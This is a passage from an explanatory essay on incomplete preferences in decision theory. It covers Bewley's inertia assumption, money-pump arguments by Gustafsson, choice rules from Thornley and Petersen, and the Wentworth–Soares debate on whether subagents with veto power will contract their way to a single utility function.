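It isn't obvious what the status quo is. In standard decision theory, an agent starts by choosing a plan for its whole life that covers everything that might happen, so it has no earlier position to stick to. Even if we picked one, choosing a plan the agent can't rank against that position would be as rational as choosing one it prefers. Bewley therefore adds inertia as an extra assumption instead of trying to derive it from rationality. He gives three versions of the assumption and argues that rational agents can satisfy it.

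In the simplest version, an agent following an undominated plan is surprised by an opportunity to which it had given probability zero. If the old plan is still feasible, the agent changes it only for a new plan that it prefers. The status quo is what the agent plans to do, which may differ from what it holds. Someone who has decided to sell her house tomorrow compares a surprise offer with the sale, not with keeping the house. Bewley doesn't think it irrational to be surprised, since a false assumption is irrational only if there was good reason to doubt it.

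A series of surprise offers can't pump such an agent. Every time it switches, it prefers the new plan to the old one, so the new plan has a higher expected value under every distribution in its set. If it moves from X to Y and later from Y to Z, then for each distribution:

expected value of X < expected value of Y < expected value of Z

The agent can therefore never return to X or end up with something worse. In the pizza example, an agent that holds A+ refuses B, so the pump from A+ to B to A never starts. The argument assumes that the agent's beliefs don't change between offers. If they do, the agent may pay to switch and later pay to switch back, but so may an agent with complete preferences.

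### Offers that the agent foresees

In the second version, the agent knows in advance that opportunities may come, and at each date we can tell the new ones from the old. It can ignore any new set of opportunities without penalty, and its total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each set. A plan has the *inertia property* if the agent uses new opportunities only when, at the time they arrive, it prefers using them to leaving them alone.

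In some decision problems, no undominated plan satisfies inertia. Elga's two bets, the first against a proposition and the second on it, are an example. The agent has a preferential gap between each bet and doing nothing, so inertia requires the agent to refuse both. But the agent prefers taking both, which guarantees a $5 gain.

Bewley's *independence assumption*, which is separate from the Independence axiom, excludes such cases. Suppose we pick, for each set of opportunities, any one of the payoff distributions the agent regards as possible. The agent's overall set of distributions must include one that combines these picks and treats the payoffs from different sets of opportunities as independent. Also, nothing that has happened by the time an opportunity arrives may carry information about its payoffs, and the payoffs from one set of opportunities may not depend on what the agent does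 with another. Under these conditions and a more technical one, at least one plan is undominated and has the inertia property (Theorem 3).

The plan treats each set of opportunities as a separate small problem. If refusing everything in it is undominated, the agent refuses. Otherwise, the agent picks an undominated course of action that they prefer to refusing. Each of these decisions is best under at least one distribution that the agent regards as possible, for a reason given in the later argument about undominated plans. By the independence assumption, the agent's set of possible distributions contains a single distribution that combines all of these distributions. The whole plan is best under that distribution, so no other plan can be better under every distribution in the agent's set.

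Elga's bets violate the assumption because refusing the first is justified only if the proposition's probability is at least 0.6, and refusing the second only if the same proposition's probability is at most 0.4. Suppose instead that the second bet concerns an unrelated proposition with the same range, 0.1 to 0.8. The agent can combine a probability of 0.7 for the first proposition with 0.3 for the second, and each bet then loses $2.50 on average. Refusing both is therefore undominated. Accepting both is also undominated, because it is best if we swap the two probabilities. Theorem 3 thus shows that a rational agent can be inert, but not that it must be.

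The theorem also doesn't cover the trades in most money-pump arguments. If an agent with A+ is offered a swap for B and then a swap of B for A, the second swap is available only if it made the first, so it can't evaluate them separately. Here Bewley relies instead on his assumption that the agent follows an undominated plan. An agent that foresees both offers has three plans, which end with A+, B and A. It prefers A+ to A, so it won't choose the plan that ends with A.

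Planning also prevents the agent from missing a foreseen gain. If it starts with A and knows that it can get A+ by way of B, keeping A is dominated by the plan to make both swaps. An agent that compared every offer only with its current holdings would still refuse to swap A for B. Bewley's agent can make both swaps if they are part of its plan. Because it doesn't prefer to deviate at either step, Bewley's definition of the status quo as planned behaviour gives it a reason to follow through.

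### The insurance example

No one can plan for every offer in this way. Bewley's third version of inertia applies to an agent that hasn't planned how to respond to some new opportunity, perhaps because it never considered that possibility. The agent takes the opportunity only if doing so is an improvement from its point of view at that moment. Bewley gives an example in which this isn't fully rational, even though the opportunity was very unlikely.

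A person must divide her spending between now and later. Her later income will be 3 in a low state and 5 in a high state, and she can borrow against it without interest. Spending x at either time gives her a utility of log(1 + x). She thinks the probability of the low state, p, is between 1/6 and 1/3. With a small probability α, someone will offer her insurance after she has borrowed and before she learns her income. The insurance would give her two more units of spending in the low state for each unit she gives up in the high state.

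Suppose she ignores the possible offer. If she borrows x, her expected utility is

log(1 + x) + p log(4 − x) + (1 − p) log(6 − x)

At p = 1/3, the best choice is x = 2, which leaves her with 1 in the low state and 3 in the high state. Borrowing slightly more would add utility at a rate of 1/3 now and subtract it at a rate of 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3 later. This plan is best under one of her probabilities, so it is undominated as long as insurance is unavailable.

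Now someone offers the insurance after all. An extra unit of spending is worth about 1/2 to her in the low state and 1/4 in the high state, and each unit of cover costs half a unit in the high state. A small amount of cover therefore changes her expected utility, per unit, by

p × 1/2 − (1 − p) × 1/2 × 1/4 = (5p − 1)/8

This is 1/12 at p = 1/3 but −1/48 at p = 1/6. She can't rank buying against not buying, so she refuses. She refuses larger amounts of cover too, because each further unit is worth less to her.

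Suppose instead that she had planned for the offer by borrowing slightly more than 2 and buying the same amount of cover if it became available. With insurance, she would still have 1 in the low state, but each extra unit borrowed would leave her with one and a half units less in the high state, one to repay the loan and half to pay for the cover. Without insurance, she would lose one unit in each state. Her expected utility would then change by the following amount per extra unit borrowed.

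| | At p = 1/6 | At p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone offers insurance | +1/48 | +1/12 |
| No one offers insurance | +1/24 | 0 |

The overall change is α times the top row plus 1 − α times the bottom row. It is positive at both ends of her range, and so at every probability in between, however small α is. The smaller α is, the less extra she should borrow, but some extra borrowing is always an improvement. She prefers the new plan because its expected utility is higher at every probability in her range, even though it leaves her worse off in some states, such as when no one offers insurance and her income is low.

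The improvement also depends on her carrying out the plan. When the offer arrives, she still can't rank buying a little insurance against buying none. If she borrowed more and then refused the insurance, she would gain nothing at p = 1/3, and for any definite amount of extra borrowing she would lose slightly. She must therefore buy the insurance because she planned to, even though she doesn't prefer buying it at that moment.

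If she had chosen her borrowing by maximising at some p below 1/3, it would have been rational to plan to refuse the insurance if α was small enough. To avoid the problem, Bewley therefore considers allowing only plans that are best at a probability inside the range rather than at its edge. But this conflicts with inertia, because the only undominated plan that an agent prefers to its status quo may be one that is best at a probability near the edge.

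He concludes that it is irrational for her to ignore the possible offer. This is an important concession to those who think trade opportunities matter, because it means that an offer that may never come can change which plans are undominated today, and that an agent that reacts only to current offers can do worse than it needed to. It doesn't follow that she must complete her preferences. Her range is still 1/6 to 1/3 after she adopts the better plan, and she adopted it because it was better under every probability in that range. An agent with a single probability can make a similar mistake. If her only probability were 1/3, she would buy insurance when it was offered, but she would have borrowed more beforehand had she foreseen the offer.

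The remaining case for the third version rests on *bounded rationality*, the idea that we should judge people by what is reasonable given their limitations. Bewley argues that no one can draw up a complete plan for life, even with faster computers, because people lack the imagination. A sensible person instead makes approximate plans and uses rules of thumb, which she changes only when the change is an improvement. This saves her from constantly revising her plans and considering every new option. Bewley admits that there is little more to say for the third version, and this defence is weaker than the one he gives for surprise offers.

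### Mandler on keeping the status quo

The economist Michael Mandler also defends keeping the status quo, using evidence that behavioural economists usually treat as a sign of irrationality. People often demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it (the *endowment effect*). The rain ticket gives a simple explanation. An agent whose probabilities for rain range from 0.3 to 0.6 pays at most 30 cents for the ticket but wants at least 60 to part with it, even though its opinion about the weather hasn't changed. In *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (2025), Mandler describes the general pattern as a kink at the agent's current position. The agent has no single rate at which it will exchange a little of one good for a little of another, so it demands a lot of one to give up the other.

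Behavioural economists usually explain such choices by letting preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats someone as a different agent every time her possessions change. It then becomes impossible to judge whether a trade has made her better off, and many claims about preferences become untestable. If her preferences are instead incomplete, one unchanging set can explain why she keeps what she has in each case. Keeping it is also consistent with her self-interest, so Mandler sees no reason for the habit to disappear.

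Mandler goes further in *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), arguing that an agent can safely violate one of the standard axioms however we define preference. Preferences can be incomplete if they are judgements about the agent's own welfare, and a sequence of them can be intransitive if they are choices. For example, the pizza trader that refuses every swap across a gap never loses, but its ranking is intransitive if we treat its refusals as preferences. Bewley says that inertia *prevents* intransitive choices, but he is talking about the switches an agent actually makes, each of which is an improvement. Mandler's intransitivity appears only when we count the refusals too.

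Elsewhere in *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler calls keeping the status quo the simplest protection against manipulation, so there may be others. *Choices without preferences*, an article in *Psychological Review*, makes this explicit by separating how an agent evaluates options from the policy it uses to act on its evaluations. On this view, the endowment effect reflects a cautious policy rather than a special dislike of losses. Another workable policy is to pick an arbitrary value and apply it consistently. An agent that did this with the rain ticket might pick 50 cents and trade at any other price. Its trades would look like those of an agent with complete preferences, though it would have no reason to pick 50 cents over 40.

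Experiments are needed to tell whether people's reluctance to trade comes from gaps in their preferences. Mandler's argument defends their rationality by showing that keeping the status quo protects them from losses. It doesn't show that they miss no gains, and in Bewley's insurance example they do miss some.

### The gains that inertia passes up

Elga thinks that missing a gain can be as irrational as suffering a loss. His main premise is that a rational agent who knows that both of Elga's bets are coming will accept at least one. He offers no argument for it beyond asking readers to imagine someone who wants only money, knows what is coming and refuses both. As Elga notes, the philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted that such refusals can be rational, because he thought an agent need not use the same probability in both decisions. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley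 and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that an agent with a range of probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga fails to make his case.

Some agents with a range of probabilities need only foresight to take both bets. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that ranks every gamble by its lowest expected value across the range. In a later correction, Elga accepts that an agent who follows this rule and predicts its own choices will take both bets. With a range from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet alone has a lowest expected value of −$5, while the two together are worth $5 for certain, so the agent knows that if it accepts the first, it will accept the second. If it refuses the first, it will also refuse the second, because the second alone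 has a lowest expected value of −$7.50. The agent accepts the first bet because accepting leads to $5 and refusing leads to nothing.

An inertial agent that compares each offer with its holdings can't reason this way. If it accepts the first bet, it will have a gap between adding the second and stopping there, so it will stop. Because it foresees this, it has no preference for accepting the first bet either. It gets the $5 only if it plans to take both bets and sticks to the plan. Bewley's theory requires the agent to follow an undominated plan when it foresees the offers, so the objection applies to a cruder form of inertia than his.

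When offers come as a surprise, whether complete preferences would help depends on the kind of trade. The agent that holds A and refuses B never learns that B could have got it A+, but completing its preferences might not have helped. With the order A+, A, B, it would still refuse B and keep A. With the order B, A+, A, it would accept B but then refuse A+. Only the order A+, B, A leads it to A+. Inertia does worse with Elga's bets. An agent with a single probability always takes at least one of them, because any probability is either below 0.6 or above 0.4. Bewley's agent refuses both and misses a certain $5, unless it takes account of having refused the first bet when the second arrives.

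## Losing through a sequence of trades, and rules of choice that prevent it

An agent never loses by trading if it accepts only what it prefers to its current plan, as Bewley's agent does when it receives unexpected offers. But an agent with a gap in its preferences between two options can still swap one for the other, and the standard money pump for completeness is aimed at agents that sometimes do.

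*Money-Pump Arguments* gives a careful version. Let A+ be the Fabergé egg with a dollar, A the egg alone and B the wedding album. The agent has A+ and knows from the start that a trader will offer it B for A+ and then A for B. Its preferential gaps between B and each of the other two options permit both trades, but making both leaves it a dollar worse off than keeping A+.

This pump is *non-forcing*. In a forcing pump, rationality requires the agent to take every step, but here the agent can rationally accept or refuse either offer. Gustafsson admits that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may stop at B, which does it no harm and leaves the trader with an egg instead of an album.

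### Why permission might be enough

Gustafsson nevertheless thinks an agent should not be permitted to make both trades. He starts from a principle he calls *Unexploitability*, according to which it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. Making both trades violates this principle. He uses three more principles to determine which trade is the mistake.

- *Rational Decomposition.* If an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order but it makes an irrational sequence of choices, then at least one of those choices is irrational. Otherwise there would be no moment at which rationality could steer the agent away from the sequence.
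- *Decision-Tree Separability.* Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- *Future-Choice Independence.* Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, though it may depend on what the agent expects to do.

When the second offer arrives, only A and B are left. The agent has a gap between them, so by Separability it isn't irrational to take A. The first trade must therefore be the irrational one. Gustafsson thinks regret also supports this conclusion, because the agent prefers the A+ it gave up in the first trade to A, but doesn't prefer the B it gave up in the second. By the third principle, the first trade is irrational even if the agent would have stopped at B.

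Suppose an agent can either keep an item or move on to a choice between a worse version of that item and some other option. The agent must keep the item unless it prefers the other option to the worse version. We can call this general conclusion the *precaution rule*.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz challenges Rational Decomposition with the example of an agent that is undecided between two complete orderings, B over A+ over A and A+ over A over B. The first ordering favours the first trade and the second favours the second, so arguably neither trade is irrational. Yet both orderings rank A+ above A, so they agree that making both trades is a mistake. Gustafsson replies that this agent isn't looking ahead when it makes the first trade. Rabinowicz suggested making the agent mistakenly confident that it would stop at B, but Gustafsson answers that a ban on the sequence, without a ban on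 either trade, still couldn't guide the agent at any moment. The ban couldn't guide it at the second offer by telling it not to complete the sequence, because the second trade would then be irrational, and Separability excludes that.

### Four offers

So far the argument counts against a trade, not against the agent's preferences. An agent that obeys the precaution rule keeps A+ and loses nothing. To show that the gap in the agent's preferences is itself irrational, Gustafsson needs a second money pump, in which obeying the rule makes the agent lose.

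Let A− be the egg minus a dollar, and B− the album minus a dollar. The agent again starts with A+ and has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album. It will receive up to four offers, and trading stops when it accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent would get for A+ | Where refusing could lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− or B | Must accept |
| 2 | A− | B | May do either |
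| 3 | B | A+ or B− | Must accept |
| 4 | B− | A+ | May do either |

The agent reasons backward from the fourth offer, where it has a gap between A+ and B− and so might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get it anything it prefers to B, so the precaution rule requires it to accept B. The second offer is then effectively a choice between A− and B, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with A−, which is worse than A, or with B, which it doesn't prefer to A. The rule therefore requires it to accept A, and it pays a dollar although it could have kept A+ by refusing every offer.

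This pump is forcing, and repeating the pattern with gradually smaller payments can make the agent pay a large sum at the start. The argument needs more assumptions than the three principles above. The agent must predict its own later choices and work backwards from them. A gap that survives a small loss on one side must also survive a small loss on the other, or B− might not exist. Such a series of offers must be possible. Finally, preferences that force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation must be irrational in every situation. Gustafsson defends this last assumption by arguing that rationality shouldn't be a matter of luck, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the agent is to meet such a trader.

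Under the precaution rule, an agent may swap A+ for B if that is the only offer, but the same swap becomes irrational if the trader adds a second offer that the agent is free to ignore. This is hard to believe if the agent is certain it would ignore the second offer, perhaps because it always breaks ties in a particular way. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumption about the agent's beliefs, so certainty doesn't affect it. In his view, the objection would succeed only if breaking the tie the other way were irrational at that point. Such a requirement would contradict Separability, since the agent's options would then be the same whether or not it used to have A+.

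### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley stresses that the conclusion of a money-pump argument depends on substantive assumptions, so it isn't a theorem. He thinks one crucial assumption is probably false. He also proposes that agents with incomplete preferences follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down.

This rule blocks the two-trade pump at its second step. An agent that has swapped A+ for B has turned down A+, so it may not take A. The rule also blocks the four-offer pump, because the agent may not accept A− after refusing A, or B− after refusing B. Refusing the first offer can now lead only to A+ or B, neither of which is worse than A. Since the agent prefers A+ to A, it should refuse that offer even under Gustafsson's cautious way of reasoning backwards.

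If an agent's preferences are transitive, the rule never makes it choose against them. Suppose the rule forbids Y because the agent has turned down X and prefers X to Y. If the agent prefers Y to another available option Z, then it also prefers X to Z, so the rule forbids Z too. However, the rule can forbid every available option. An agent that gives up A+ for a gamble and loses may have only options worse than A+ left, and it then needs some other way to choose among them.

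Under Thornley's rule, an agent's choice between A and B depends on its past. An agent that gave up A+ for B must keep B, while one that started with B may trade it for A. Mandler's defence of intransitive choices applies to this kind of dependence.

The same dependence gives us a test for gaps, and one of Mandler's titles describes indifference and incompleteness as "distinguished by rational trade". Suppose an agent with a complete ordering is indifferent between two options. It can swap them back and forth at random, and accept every other trade it doesn't disfavour, without remembering anything, because its utility never falls. But if an agent with our example's gaps accepted every swap across a gap, it could go from A+ to B to A and lose a dollar. To avoid this, it must either have a policy of refusing some of these swaps or let its answer depend on its earlier trades.

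But looking back at the options it has turned down doesn't ensure that an agent secures every gain. An agent that starts with A can refuse to trade it for B, and so miss the chance to trade B for A+, without breaking Thornley's rule, because B isn't better than A.

### Choosing among plans

Petersen fixes this problem with a rule for whole plans. He starts from a rule for single choices that the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) calls *Strong Maximality* in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, the agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another available option. The agent then eliminates any remaining option it considers exactly as good as one already eliminated, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more.

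The second step makes no difference if preferences are transitive. If the agent prefers Y to Z and is indifferent between Z and X, it also prefers Y to X, so the first step already eliminates X. Bradley wants a rule that works without transitivity, so he requires only *Suzumura consistency*. This means that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the agent doesn't prefer the last to the first. He proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for Strong Maximality always to leave at least one option.

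Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, permits a plan at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- (a) The plan is strongly maximal among those still available.
- (b) No other plan that meets (a) was more choiceworthy earlier, in the sense that it was acceptable when this one wasn't.

In the two-trade pump, the rule works as follows.

1. At the start, the agent can end with A+, B or A. It prefers A+ to A, so it crosses out A. It can't rank A+ and B, so both are acceptable.
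2. If it keeps A+, the dealing ends. If it swaps A+ for B, it must next choose between B and A.
3. It has a gap between B and A, so both meet condition (a). But B was acceptable at the start and A wasn't, so only B meets condition (b). The agent refuses the second trade.

The agent has never preferred B to A. Condition (b) rules out A because A+ made A unacceptable at the start but left B acceptable.

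In the four-offer pump, the agent rules out A and A− at the start because A+ is available, and rules out B− because B is. It therefore refuses the first two offers, may accept B at the third, and refuses B− if it gets that far. When an agent starts with A and can trade it for B and then B for A+, the only unacceptable plan is to keep A. The agent must therefore accept B, and may then keep B or trade it for A+.

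The rule also ensures that the agent accepts at least one of Elga's bets, as Elga demands, without having to settle on a single probability. Taking both bets gives the agent $5 for certain, so refusing both is unacceptable. If the proposition has probability p, taking only the second bet is worth 25p − 10 dollars on average, which is more than $5 when p is above 0.6. This plan is therefore acceptable at the start, so if the agent refuses the first bet, condition (b) requires it to take the second.

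### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

What an agent does in a sequence of choices also depends on how it looks ahead. A *myopic* agent treats every choice as its last. The other three approaches use foresight:

- A *naive* agent considers all the plans now available, starts on one that its rule allows and reconsiders at each step. It doesn't ask whether it will later depart from the plan.
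- A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it would choose later. It works backwards and considers only plans that it would actually carry out.
- A *resolute* agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would prefer to do something else when the time comes.

Petersen proves six propositions about the first three kinds of agent, all of them with Suzumura-consistent preferences.

| Proposition | Approach and rule | Situation | Result |
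|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, Strong Maximality | No chance events | No forcing pump works |
| 2 | Naive, Dynamic Strong Maximality | Known tree, no chance events | Acceptable plans stay acceptable |
| 3 | Naive, Dynamic Strong Maximality | Chance events with probabilities that don't depend on plans | Acceptable plans stay acceptable |
| 4 | Sophisticated, Strong Maximality | No chance events | The agent may choose an unacceptable outcome |
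| 5 | Sophisticated, Dynamic Strong Maximality | Known tree, no chance events | The agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | Sophisticated, Dynamic Strong Maximality | Chance events, even if their probabilities depend on plans | Acceptable plans stay acceptable |

Proposition 1 holds without foresight or the refined rule. At every step of a forcing pump, a myopic agent prefers what it gets to what it gives up. If it ended with something worse than it started with, its preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. Gustafsson's four-offer pump isn't a counterexample, because a myopic agent compares A with the A+ it already has and refuses the first offer. The pump works only on agents that look ahead cautiously. But Proposition 1 doesn't cover non-forcing pumps, in which a myopic agent can still go from A+ to B to A.

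By Proposition 2, an agent that follows the refined rule never finds that a plan it accepted earlier has become unacceptable, or that an unacceptable one has become acceptable. Petersen derives from this that the agent can reach all the final outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, and no others.

With chance events, a plan has to say what the agent will do in each case. Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability h. Then, under each utility function in the agent's set,

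value of plan = h × value of what it does on heads + (1 − h) × value of what it does on tails

Propositions 3 and 6 assume that the agent evaluates plans in this way and that its preferences between plans don't change as it moves through the tree. Proposition 3 also assumes that h is the same whatever the agent plans to do after the coin lands. Under that assumption, replacing its choice on heads with a better one improves the whole plan, as long as heads is possible. If h depended on the agent's plan, planning the better choice might make heads less likely and the whole plan worse.

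Petersen also gives the agent a single probability for each event, so all the gaps in its preferences come from its values. The propositions about chance therefore don't formally cover Bewley's agent, whose gaps come from its beliefs. They don't formally cover Elga's bets either, although the rule gives a sensible answer for those bets.

Sophisticated choice needs an extra procedure to handle gaps, because working backwards normally requires a single prediction about each later choice, and a gap doesn't determine one. Rabinowicz proposed *splitting* the problem: the agent works out a solution for each choice it might make later, then compares the solutions. This is enough to avoid the loss in the two-trade pump, because no solution ends with A. If the agent assumes it would take A at the second offer, it keeps A+. If it assumes it would keep B, both A+ and B are acceptable.

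Proposition 4 shows that splitting isn't always enough when the agent uses ordinary Strong Maximality, because an option can be acceptable in every local comparison and still be unacceptable in the full set. Suppose the agent prefers Y to Z, is indifferent between Z and X, and has a preferential gap between X and Y. These preferences aren't transitive, but they are Suzumura consistent. The agent must either take Y or move on to a choice between X and Z.

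Applied to all three options at once, Strong Maximality rules out Z because Y is better, and then X because X is no better than Z, leaving only Y. But a sophisticated agent starts with the later choice, between X and Z, where both are acceptable. If it assumes it would take Z, Y is the only solution. If it assumes it would take X, it compares X with Y and can't rank them. Z is no longer among the options compared, so nothing rules out X, and the agent may end with it.

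The refined rule handles this case because condition (b) depends on whether the options were acceptable in the full set of plans, where Y was and X wasn't. Proposition 5 generalises the result to all known trees without chance events. Proposition 6 extends it to problems where the agent's plans affect the probabilities, for instance because someone predicts what the agent will do and sets the prizes accordingly.

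Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, since by definition they never carry out a plan that was unacceptable at the start. However, they may later have to choose an option they disprefer. Gustafsson regards this as irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, including any reasons to keep to a plan. Naive and sophisticated agents that follow Dynamic Strong Maximality avoid this objection, because condition (b) compares only plans that already meet condition (a) and so never requires them to take an option when they prefer another that is still available.

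### Do these rules need memory?

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* asks why Gustafsson, in his argument against cyclic preferences, seems to assume that agents can't remember anything. It points out that the agent in the standard pump acts as if every choice were its last. This agent lacks foresight more than memory. Gustafsson agrees that an agent with foresight can avoid the standard pump, but his later pumps work against agents that look ahead. Under separability, these agents can remember their earlier choices, but those choices don't affect what it is rational to do now.

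An agent with incomplete preferences needs some record of its past to use either Thornley's rule or Petersen's. If it holds B and has forgotten that it could have had A+, it has no way to know that it should refuse A. For Thornley's rule, the agent only needs to remember the best options it has refused, because anything worse than another refused option is also worse than one of the best. An agent that knows the whole decision tree and its own position in it can work out what it could have had.

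Chance events make greater demands. Recall Mira, who has no rate of exchange between matchsticks and marbles. Suppose a fair coin decides what she can choose from, with each pair giving matchsticks first and marbles second:

- On heads, she can have (1, 1) or (4, 0).
- On tails, she can have (1, 1) or (0, 4).

If she plans to take the other prize whichever way the coin lands, she gets (2, 2) on average, which she prefers to taking (1, 1) both ways. Planning to take (1, 1) on only one side of the coin is acceptable, because she can't rank the average result against (2, 2). So if the coin lands on heads and she takes (1, 1), she has followed an acceptable plan only if she would have taken (0, 4) on tails. Thornley's rule can't stop her from following the bad plan, because after heads she has refused only (4, 0), which she doesn't prefer to (1, 1). To avoid bad plans, she has to remember what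 she planned to do if the coin had landed the other way.

An agent can do without such records if it refuses every swap between options that its preferences don't rank. It then needs to know only what it holds, but it gives up gains as a result.

### Are they a sunk-cost mistake?

Once the agent holds B, it can't get A+ back. Gustafsson calls the loss of A+ a sunk cost, which shouldn't influence the choice between B and A. But people usually object to sunk costs because they lead someone to choose what she likes less, as when she would rather leave a bad film but stays because she has paid for the ticket. Thornley's and Petersen's rules don't have this effect. Under these rules, the past affects the choice only when the agent's present preferences don't settle it, and the agent doesn't prefer any alternative to the option it then chooses.

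Gustafsson also answers this defence. He considers six forms of resolute choice, and the hardest to dismiss is the *Conservative Approach*, which tells an agent to follow the plan it has adopted unless it prefers not to. He grants that this doesn't ask the agent to go against its preferences, and that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he doesn't think rationality requires it.

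Suppose the agent planned to keep A+ and has reached the fourth offer, B−. The agent never preferred A+ to B−. It had presumably rejected a plan ending in B− only because another plan ended in B, and B is no longer available. Gustafsson therefore sees nothing irrational in taking B− now, though he accepts that doing so makes the earlier refusal of B look irrational.

Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires at the fourth offer. But the agent risks a loss only if it might actually take B−. An agent that reliably follows Petersen's rule won't take it, so it can safely refuse all four offers. The precaution rule still forbids refusing the first, because the rule doesn't depend on how the agent will in fact choose. The argument then shows that the agent violates the precaution rule, but not that it loses anything, and the reason for accepting the rule was that it seemed to prevent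 losses. Gustafsson's argument is therefore much weaker as a prediction about trade than as a claim about ideal rationality.

### Does the agent act on its preferences alone?

Someone could try to bring the past into the agent's preferences by redescribing the outcomes, so that the agent distinguishes A from "A when I could have kept A+" and prefers B to the latter. Gustafsson calls this the *Fine-Grained Approach* and objects that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. Without limits on how finely we describe outcomes, we could also make any behaviour look consistent, even that of an agent with cyclic preferences.

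Thornley and Petersen don't need this redescription. Their agents care about eggs, albums and dollars in the same way throughout, and have no separate wish to keep to a plan or avoid being exploited. The agent has no preference between B and A, so both rules settle that choice using only its other preferences. They forbid A because the agent prefers A+ to A, and would allow A if it didn't.

Those preferences still don't determine everything the agent does. In the two-trade pump, they rule out A and leave A+ and B. The agent may choose between them by tossing a coin, and it may toss again if it faces the same offers tomorrow.

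## The argument that subagents will contract their way to one utility function

An agent doesn't need a memory or a plan to avoid losing through trade if every part of it can veto a swap. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee of two that orders pizza and changes its order only when both members agree. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. But the first member vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushrooms, and the second vetoes the reverse, so the committee has a preferential gap between the two and keeps whichever it has.

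Nobody can money-pump this committee, because it never accepts a swap that makes either member worse off. Bewley's agent is likewise safe from surprise offers, because it never accepts a swap that lowers its expected utility under any of its probability distributions.

Wentworth calls the members *subagents*. Each has a complete ordering, and he shows that such a committee can reproduce any transitive preferences over finitely many options. Suppose an agent has a gap between X and Y. Some completion of its preferences ranks X higher, and another ranks Y higher. A committee with a member for each of these orderings refuses to swap X for Y or Y for X. No member vetoes a swap that the agent prefers, because every completion keeps the agent's existing preferences. Mathematicians call the size of the smallest committee that works the *order dimension* of the preferences. With A, A+ and B there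 are three strict completions, but two members are enough: one ranks A+ above A above B, and the other ranks B above A+ above A.

Wentworth thought it would be misleading to describe the committee by a single completion of its preferences, though we could do so. It would suggest a hidden preference between pepperoni and mushrooms, when the committee just keeps whichever it has. Calling the committee indifferent seemed wrong too, since an indifferent agent will swap back and forth as long as the swaps are free. He concluded that a system can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function.

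Wentworth also wanted to describe systems whose choices depend on their history. One of his examples is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The preferences become consistent if we split New York into two states, one for each route. The traveller can never swap one of these states for the other, so the gap between them is permanent. Wentworth cared most about financial markets, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. No trader gives wealth away just to change that distribution.

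### Gains that the members could share

The committee's vetoes, like inertia, can make it miss sure gains, and Wentworth didn't expect this to change. Many systems are hard to exploit because competitors soon take the resources of those that aren't, but he saw no comparable pressure on a system to take every sure gain.

Nate Soares disagreed. He accepted that resisting exploitation isn't enough to give a system a utility function, and that the system must also take sure gains. But he expected intelligent members to find a way of taking them, simply because they want what they would gain. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob two trades:

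- Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms.
- Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. But together the trades would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob with what he had before. If they accept both and Alice gives Bob a pepper, each gains one.

Soares thought such members could often manage without side payments. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two offers arrives. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. Each would veto the offer that costs them $1. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

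The members need to know more than each other's utility functions to reach such agreements, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary and they can't just maximise the sum of their utilities. Soares thinks they also need a shared idea of what counts as fair. He also grants that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding exploitation. Wentworth's example was the organs of the body, which don't make side deals with each other. Soares's argument therefore applies to members clever enough to see what a deal would bring them.

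### Trading vetoes

Wentworth came to agree with Soares, and *Why Not Subagents?* applies the argument to the shared pizza. As before, David scores A at 1, A+ at 2 and B at 3, and John scores them at 2, 3 and 1. (The original example also includes a cheese pizza that both like least and a sausage pizza that both like best.) John vetoes a swap from A to B, and David vetoes a swap from B to A+.

In the simplest case, John and David have A and know that someone will offer them B for it, and then A+ for B. If they both drop their vetoes, they end up with A+, and each gains a point. Foresight alone wouldn't achieve this, because David would veto the second swap once they had B, and John, expecting that, would veto the first. They need a contract that binds David before the first offer arrives.

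The terms of the contract matter more when the offers depend on chance. Suppose David and John start with A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. They will get one offer, which is B if they have A and A+ if they have B.

| Contract | Chance of ending with A | With A+ | With B | David's expected score | John's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
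| Both drop their vetoes | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John drops his, and David drops his with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

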